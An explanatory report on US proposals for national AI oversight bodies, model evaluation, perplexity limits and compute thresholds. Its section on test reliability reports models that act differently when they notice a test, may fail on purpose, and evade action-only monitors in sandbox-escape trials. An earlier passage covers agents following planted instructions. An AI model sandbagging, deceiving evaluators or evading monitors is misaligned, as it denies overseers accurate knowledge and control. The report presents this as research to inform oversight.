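# National commissions for assessing AI progress and licensing advanced systems

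## What a national AI commission would do, and the main proposals

A national AI commission is a public body that oversees advanced artificial intelligence in one country. Proposals give it up to three tasks: to assess how capable AI systems have become, to license and inspect the most powerful of them, and to plan for the job losses and social disruption they may cause. Few of the proposals use the word "commission". Lawmakers have drafted offices, centres, programmes and a cabinet-level agency, and their names are a poor guide to their powers, so "national AI body" here means any of them. Most of the detailed proposals are American, and by early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of them.

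### Three jobs, together or apart

Assessment is the most modest job a commission would do. Much of the knowledge about a new model's abilities is held by the company that built it, so a government has to test the model, make the company report, or both. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill, is largely about assessment. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, one of its backers, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, to track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors. Its sponsors were responding to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

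A licence is permission that the law requires before a developer trains a model, uses it inside the company or releases it. A licence means little unless inspectors check that the developer keeps to its conditions. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that vetting should be mandatory because the United States has long regulated products that can affect the health and safety of many people, and AI models are now among them. Sexton concedes that catastrophes such as an AI-assisted bioweapon were still theoretical in August 2026, though dangerous capabilities, above all in hacking, already existed. Whether licensing looks prudent or premature depends largely on how much weight a reader gives to that gap between capability and harm.

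Planning deals with job losses caused by AI that works as intended. It ranges from collecting data on layoffs to preparing retraining and income support.

There are decent reasons for one commission to both assess AI progress and license advanced systems. An official who decides on licences without independent measurements has to rely on the developer's claims, and the same measurements could give a labour ministry early warning of which occupations AI will affect next. People who can test an advanced model are also scarce, and two agencies would compete for them. Combining the jobs is also convenient for legislators. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members published in June 2026, combined rules for the most advanced models with a voluntary federal testing programme and a duty to disclose AI-related mass layoffs, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes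 Federal*. The draft also included older bipartisan measures, one of which would write CAISI into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The arguments for separating assessment from licensing are about incentives. A testing institute that depends on voluntary access may learn less once a company can lose its licence over the findings, although a legal duty to hand over models would remove much of that worry. A body that has approved a model also has a motive to keep finding it safe. Planning has less in common with either job, because it relies on payroll records and benefit systems and needs economists more than people who can test a model for knowledge of pathogens. On balance, the case for combining assessment with licensing looks much stronger than the case for adding planning to either, because a licensing body needs test results every day but could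 manage with occasional updates from the labour department.

### The basic terms

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

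A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper that shaped much of the later debate, added potential danger to the definition. It defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon or evading human control by deception. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions the paper proposed have to start before anyone knows whether a model has such abilities. The definition excludes narrow systems, such as a model built only to predict how toxic a compound is, which the paper said were better suited to more targeted rules. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their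 definition was too imprecise for a statute. Several American bills instead use a threshold based on the number of training operations, commonly 10^26.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might ask the model to solve virology problems, or test whether it breaks into a simulated computer network.

A threshold is the point at which a legal duty begins or tightens. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm a decision-maker will accept. A national AI body could check a compute threshold with little more than bookkeeping. It would need good evaluations to check a capability threshold, and for a risk threshold it would also need to judge how attackers,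 safeguards and luck affect the harm.

### Four kinds of body

A temporary study commission gathers evidence, makes recommendations and disbands. The U.S. Congress created one in 2018, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report in 2021. Such a commission can change what legislators believe, and its warnings appear in the findings of later bills, but it cannot compel companies to act.

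A testing institute is a permanent technical body. The best-known examples are CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Their staff evaluate models and publish methods, but they cannot compel developers to cooperate, so they see only what developers agree to show them, and their conclusions are not binding.

A regulator sets rules and can punish companies that break them, but companies do not need its permission before they act. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would create this kind of regulator. It would establish an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with the authority to make rules and receive incident reports, according to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The same official would license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess a developer's safety measures.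 The models themselves would not need a licence, so a bill that uses the word "license" does not necessarily require one for models.

A licensing authority changes the default so that a company must wait for approval before it can proceed. Delay therefore acts as a policy tool, even if no one intends it to, and much of the opposition to licensing comes from objections to this wait.

In 2026 the distinction between a testing institute and a licensing authority became less clear in practice. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models as a limited preview for selected partners because the US government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, regards this as a formal practice of government approval for public releases. "Formal" may be too strong a word for something that began as a request.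 Still, a company that waits for approval is behaving much as it would under a licence, though no statute specifies who decides, on what grounds and how to appeal.

### From the 2023 calls for licensing to the current bills

In 2023 OpenAI openly called for licences for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That July, Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim.

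The paper argues that AI is hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely used model, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. It therefore treats companies' own safety efforts as a useful first step that is unlikely to be enough. Governments would also need a process for writing safety standards, visibility into what developers are doing (through registration and reporting, for example), and some means of securing compliance. The paper presents licensing only as one option for compliance, alongside a supervisory authority that can identify and penalise breaches, and is firmer about licensing deployment than development. It warns against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly, and leaves AI's other harms to a wider set of policies. It also suggests some stricter standards,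 including avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next, an idea that reappeared in a congressional draft in December 2026.

A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, came close to the paper's design. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with two Democrats, another Republican and an independent. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review models before deployment for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office would also have reported to Congress on unforeseen dangers, so it would have done two of the three jobs, but not the one concerning employment. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

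Opinion in Washington had by then begun to turn against regulation, and according to CSIS, the federal government went on to oppose states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the next shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and Trump administration officials began to take the security risks seriously. All but one of the current proposals came after that announcement.

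Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to a Department of Energy programme for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later action.

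The Great American AI Act came out as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment without filing it as a bill. Reactions focused on pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, who praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its limits on the states. Bullock similarly called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because of the pre-emption clause. In July the sponsors turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and no action beyond referral to two House committees. Trahan,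 one of the two lead sponsors, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November in a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

Sources disagree about whether the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has been introduced. MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 3 September. The sponsors' announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming", and the sponsors are the better authority on this. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses "superintelligence" more broadly than most people do, to include systems that only match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

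Rep. Sara Jacobs's office first outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations (SAFE) AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors published draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, in a release that Targeted News Service also carried.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Date | Purpose | Status, early December 2026 |
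|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | 29 September 2025 | Compulsory federal testing before release | In Senate committee |
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | June 2026 | Federal framework for frontier AI, with three-year pre-emption | Discussion draft; one part became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | 23 July 2026; revised November | Transparency and independent assessment of large developers | Original in House committees; Trahan leads the revision |
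| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders (I), Rep. Casar (D) | 3 September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a regulator sets rules | Announced as forthcoming |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Outline 19 November, draft 2 December 2026 | Federal safety requirements for frontier models | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | 3 December 2026 | Government approval before release | Newly announced for introduction |

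### After the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, when they will decide which bills get a vote. In the outgoing House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, so proposals from November and December are best read as opening positions for the next Congress.

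Those positions are closer together than the June draft suggested. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act and found that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. Only MONITOR would set up full licensing. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

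The proposals have less Republican support. SAFE is the only one of the three texts with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Jay Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not joined the revision, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Democrats will need Republican votes because most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Meanwhile, the White House is acting without a statute. Its superintelligence task force, the "SI Force", has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

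## Measuring how capable AI systems have become

A regulator with the power to block dangerous models needs a way to show that a particular model is dangerous. Nobody can yet determine everything a model can do by examining its internal numbers, so most of the evidence comes from evaluations. An evaluation used to settle a legal question must meet a higher standard than one used to guide a company's engineers, because a developer that loses a licence will probably challenge the test in court.

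### From a feared harm to a test result

To find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold for biological weapons, a national AI body first has to define a harm narrow enough to test. "Catastrophic misuse" is too vague, but "a person with basic laboratory training makes and releases a dangerous virus" is specific enough. The choice of harms is partly political, since nobody will test for a harm that the body leaves off its list.

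The body then works out which ability would enable that harm. Specialists break the attack into steps and ask where an unaided novice would usually fail. A model that repeats a textbook adds little, but one that can work out why an experiment failed might remove the main obstacle. Developers already do a version of this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. Setting these thresholds early helps because a company that has already built an expensive model has a strong incentive to loosen them.

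Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they need a substitute task. In one design the Forum describes, novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers measure how much access raises the success rate. Such trials are slow and expensive, so testers also use question sets and automated tasks, which are much quicker but give weaker evidence about what a real attacker would achieve.

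A low score may only mean that the tester used the model badly. Getting a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it involves improving the prompts, the tools and the "scaffold", the software that lets a model work through a long task. The effect is large enough that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate low-elicitation and high-elicitation forecasts for the same benchmarks. A government tester with two weeks and a standard interface will probably get less out of a model than its users will in a year. The tester also needs a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because a model may refuse tasks that it is able to do.

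The body then has to compare the score with a baseline, such as novices with a search engine, human experts or an earlier model. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model is approved. If the body compares each model only with its predecessor, it may find a negligible increase every time and approve ten models in a row, even though the tenth is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. A fixed baseline of people without AI avoids this problem, though it is getting harder to find people who don't use AI.

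Finally, the body has to report how sure it is. In a hypothetical trial with 100 novices in each group, 10 succeed without the model and 20 succeed with it. The model appears to double the success rate, but the standard error of the difference is √(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 20 percentage points. The data are compatible with anything from almost no help to a tripling of the success rate.

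Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on who bears the burden of proof. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that evaluators could not rule out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could advise novices on producing bioweapons, and that this was enough to trigger additional safeguards. A statute could likewise require safeguards when evaluators cannot rule out a danger. If it instead required the regulator to prove the danger, a model with the same test results might be released without those safeguards.

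### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The trial above measures how much a model helps someone who is already trying to cause harm. To calculate the risk from that, the body would also have to estimate how many people would try, how often safeguards would stop them and how many people would die if an attempt succeeded. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

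Some regulators set limits on risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can work with such numbers because they have long records of how parts fail, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks.

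For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold used for day-to-day decisions. Training compute serves only as an initial filter, and it misses some capable models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

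A capability threshold can determine when a developer must add safeguards or stop, but not whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, which is a question about values. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to answer that question. They add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalize accepting more risk, but also gives it a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates.

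The main weakness of their scheme is its mapping from abilities to harm. If that mapping is guesswork, so is any capability threshold that a regulator derives from it. Still, outsiders can test systems against a capability threshold, so for now it is the better basis for a licence decision.

### How CAISI and the UK institute test models

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. One set of tests dealt with hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those running on American frontier models. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly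 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results show how easily someone can misuse a model, but not whether any of the seven had crossed a threshold for dangerous ability.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network that the institute had built. It estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, though the difference may matter little to an attacker who can keep trying. A more serious limitation is that the network had no active defenders, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against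 a well-protected target.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the internal numbers that make up a trained model, so CAISI could test them without permission. For a closed model, some tests require the developer to hand over the weights, and whoever holds them has to protect them from foreign intelligence services. The FAS memo proposes a secure government cluster for this. Security is a much bigger obstacle than computing power, since the cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Without such a facility, CAISI could not safely host the weights of frontier models, even if it had a legal right to demand them.

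### Measures of overall progress

Threshold tests detect particular dangers. A commission also needs to know how fast models are improving in general, if only to judge how soon its rules will go out of date.

The traditional tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. A benchmark becomes less useful as models approach the highest achievable score, because it can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to Understanding AI. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and companies then stopped reporting the scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%.

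AI systems have reached high scores on newer, harder benchmarks sooner than almost anyone expected. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had been more bullish than most, predicting that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A benchmark score written into a statute could easily be obsolete before the regulator is fully staffed. Legislatures would do better to define the dangerous ability in law and let the regulator choose the test.

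One response to saturation is to combine many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI, a research group, puts GPT-4 at about 126 on its index and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at about 162, which shows a large advance since 2023. The index cannot rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.5 Pro, because Fable 5's uncertainty range of 159 to 166 overlaps almost entirely with GPT-5.5 Pro's. The units have no natural meaning, so a model that scores 162 is not 29% more capable than one that scores 126.

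METR, an evaluation group, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long tasks take human professionals, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is easier to understand than a benchmark score because most people know the difference between an hour's work and a week's. But a system that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for most jobs. Long tasks also tend to require more specialist knowledge, so a rising figure reflects greater expertise as well as the ability to work for longer. Epoch AI found that the rate of improvement rose in 2024 by 90% on its own index and by 40% on METR's measure, so forecasts based on the two would differ a good deal.

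The share of AI research done by AI may be an especially important measure, because models that improve their successors could speed up progress in other capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models and depends on what counts as "leading" the work. A public body would want the underlying records and a definition that applied to every developer.

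A commission would also have to be careful about what it treats as the cause of faster AI progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's later use of the same training technique could explain its acceleration without AI-led research. Anthropic's estimate that Claude was still leading under 1% of the research in February 2026 is consistent with this explanation, at least for the start of the acceleration. But a model can speed up research without leading it, so the cause remains uncertain.

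### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that developers would agree on a series of thresholds, and each developer would have to demonstrate enough safeguards before passing one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ".

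Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A lower perplexity means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began resolving open mathematical problems. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

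Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data, so the quality of the predictor is what to track. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike a compute threshold, it also registers improvements that come from using the same compute more efficiently.

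OpenAI's own data show that a limit on loss alone would have missed nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. As Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss hardly changed over those almost three years, even though the models improved enormously. Nearly all of the improvement came after pretraining, much of it from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

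On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised three objections, the first being that models with similar loss can differ in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A Chinese account of the post, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore stop the weaker model first.

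Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. The remaining objection, about safety, is that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would therefore track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

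Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the gaming problem with a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would catch that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. The three, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also worry that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while a limit was in force. A company that broke the rule, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. They support the proposal anyway, because an imperfect limit would still gain time and developers could improve it later.

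The more immediate difficulty for a national AI body is that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so nobody can compare their results. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. A regulator could build one itself and keep the text secret. It could also measure loss per character, which would remove some of the distortion caused by companies dividing text into tokens differently. A licensing statute would have to decide where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules, none of which Altman and Brockman specify. Even with those decisions made, perplexity looks more useful as an early warning that a model needs close testing than as grounds for refusing it a licence.

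### Whether the tests are good enough

Every evaluator so far has relied on the model behaving in the test as it would in use, which is no longer a safe assumption. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, found that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning showed awareness that they were in a test. A model might also hide an ability by failing on purpose. A test can therefore prove that a model has a skill, such as breaking into a simulated network, but a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Larsen and colleagues suggest extra training to bring out abilities that a developer has concealed, and the same method might work on a model that conceals its own. This training requires much deeper access than an ordinary user has.

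Evaluators have often dealt with such doubts by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that this method is becoming less reliable. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. This is a particular problem for OpenAI's proposal, because its first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

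Opponents of licensing can build a strong argument on these problems. Licensing requires a test with a pass mark, and for some of the gravest dangers, such as a model that escapes human control, there is no test that most experts would trust. A regulator that used today's tests might approve a dangerous model and lend it official credibility, or hold back a harmless one. On this view, the government should fund research on evaluation first and consider licences once that research has succeeded.

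Supporters of compulsory testing reply that good tests are missing partly because nobody has to produce them. An institute that relies on voluntary access cannot plan a long trial with human volunteers around a model it may never receive, and it cannot collect comparable results if each developer decides what to share. Compulsory testing would provide a steady supply of models and a reason to spend money on measuring them. According to the FAS memo, even people who doubt particular AI risks often support developing better evaluations.

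This reply is convincing for biology and hacking, where the methods already exist and the main shortages are of access, money and volunteers, but much less so for loss of control. A larger budget alone does not show what a model would do if it believed nobody was watching, and the December findings suggest the problem is getting harder as models improve. A law could reasonably make testing compulsory at once but let the regulator block a model automatically only on the results of tests with a sound baseline and a known margin of error. For dangers that no test can yet measure, legislators would still have to decide whether a developer may proceed until someone proves the danger or must wait until it can show the model is safe.

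## Deciding which systems and companies are covered

A law that requires testing has to specify which developers it covers before anyone has tested their models. Companies and hobbyists release far more models than a regulator could examine, so the regulator needs an easy way to pick out the few that deserve attention. Most American bills use training compute for this, usually with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

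### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the compute before training starts:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the internal numbers that the model uses to process each token), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per active parameter. The rule counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rest require almost no computation.

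Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the American threshold. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations, which is less than half the American threshold but almost five times the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

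An inspector can check the developer's figure against its hardware. Suppose the developer of the larger model used 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Training would take six million seconds, or about 69 days. If the cloud invoices showed 150 days, the developer would have to explain the difference.

Compute also costs money, so a high line excludes universities and most small companies without the need for a written exemption. People disagree about how high it should be. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised a draft bill that sets the line at 10^25 operations and that he said Anthropic had written. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His warning has some basis. If the chips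 in the example rent for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^25 cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford.

But a compute threshold of 10^26 operations already excludes important models, including most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. No single compute threshold will cover those models and also exempt the startups, which is a good reason to combine compute with some measure of the developer's size.

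### The tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Under the bill's July 2026 text, any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". The two higher tiers also depend on the revenue and AI spending of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
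|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
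| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) for continuing assessment |

AI spending here means the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. It counts whether the company books it as an expense or as an investment, so a developer cannot move to a lower tier by changing its accounting.

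A company that trained the larger model above might have spent $3 billion on AI over three years and earned $20 million. Its spending would be three times what the large tier requires, but a developer has to meet both tests, and this one would earn too little. It would therefore stay in the bottom tier and avoid the safety framework, the annual audit, registration, the summaries of internal risk (normally quarterly) and the IVO. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend its model in an emergency, because that power extends to every frontier developer, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, but the Secretary would have much less information on which to act.

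The remaining duties are weaker than they look. The company must report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours. It must also publish a report when it deploys a model, but the bill defines deployment as making the model available to third parties, so a company that uses its model only for its own research doesn't have to publish one. If it does release the model, the report must cover the assessments of catastrophic risk it made under its safety framework. A bottom-tier developer doesn't need a framework, so it could publish the release date, languages and intended uses, and almost nothing about risk.

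Safe Superintelligence is one such company. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024, and it raised billions of dollars on a plan to release no product until it had built superintelligence. The result also depends on the three-year window. If the imaginary company earned $20 million *a year*, its total would be $60 million and it would owe all the duties of the large tier.

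Congress could change "and" to "or", so that meeting either test would be enough. That would also bring in frontier developers with modest AI budgets that earn $50 million from something else. Dropping the revenue test and keeping the spending test seems better, since spending pays for chips and researchers, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit.

The definition of an affiliate also needs work. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the most ordinary kind. A court might well read the clause more broadly, but it would be safer to mention direct ownership explicitly.

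These figures come from the July text, the only version on LegiScan's *US HB9925* page, and could differ in the revision Trahan announced in November.

### How a capable model can stay below the line

Training methods improve, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations two years later with 1.5 × 10^25. To cover models of the same ability, a regulator would have to cut its threshold to an eighth of the original.

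One alternative is a relative threshold, which might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. This would keep the number of regulated developers small, but the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, so a model dangerous enough to regulate in 2026 could fall below it by 2028 while remaining just as dangerous.

Distillation is a quicker way to stay under the threshold. A developer has a large "teacher" model write text and trains a smaller "student" model on it. Suppose the 1.2 × 10^26 model writes 10 trillion tokens, and a student with 50 billion active parameters trains on them. Training the student takes 3 × 10^24 operations. Writing the text takes the teacher about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^24. Even if the law counts both, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, about a ninth of the American threshold,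 though the student may have learned much of what the teacher can do.

A legislature could extend coverage to any model distilled from a covered one. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 did so if the compute used for distillation cost more than $5 million. That minimum exempts student projects, but it also exempts cheap, effective distillation, and $5 million buys more compute every year. The rule is even harder to enforce when a rival distils a model by paying for ordinary access and collecting the answers, because the rival has no reason to admit where its training data came from.

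Developers can also build on an existing model. The FRONTIER Act covers the simplest case by counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and then 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold.

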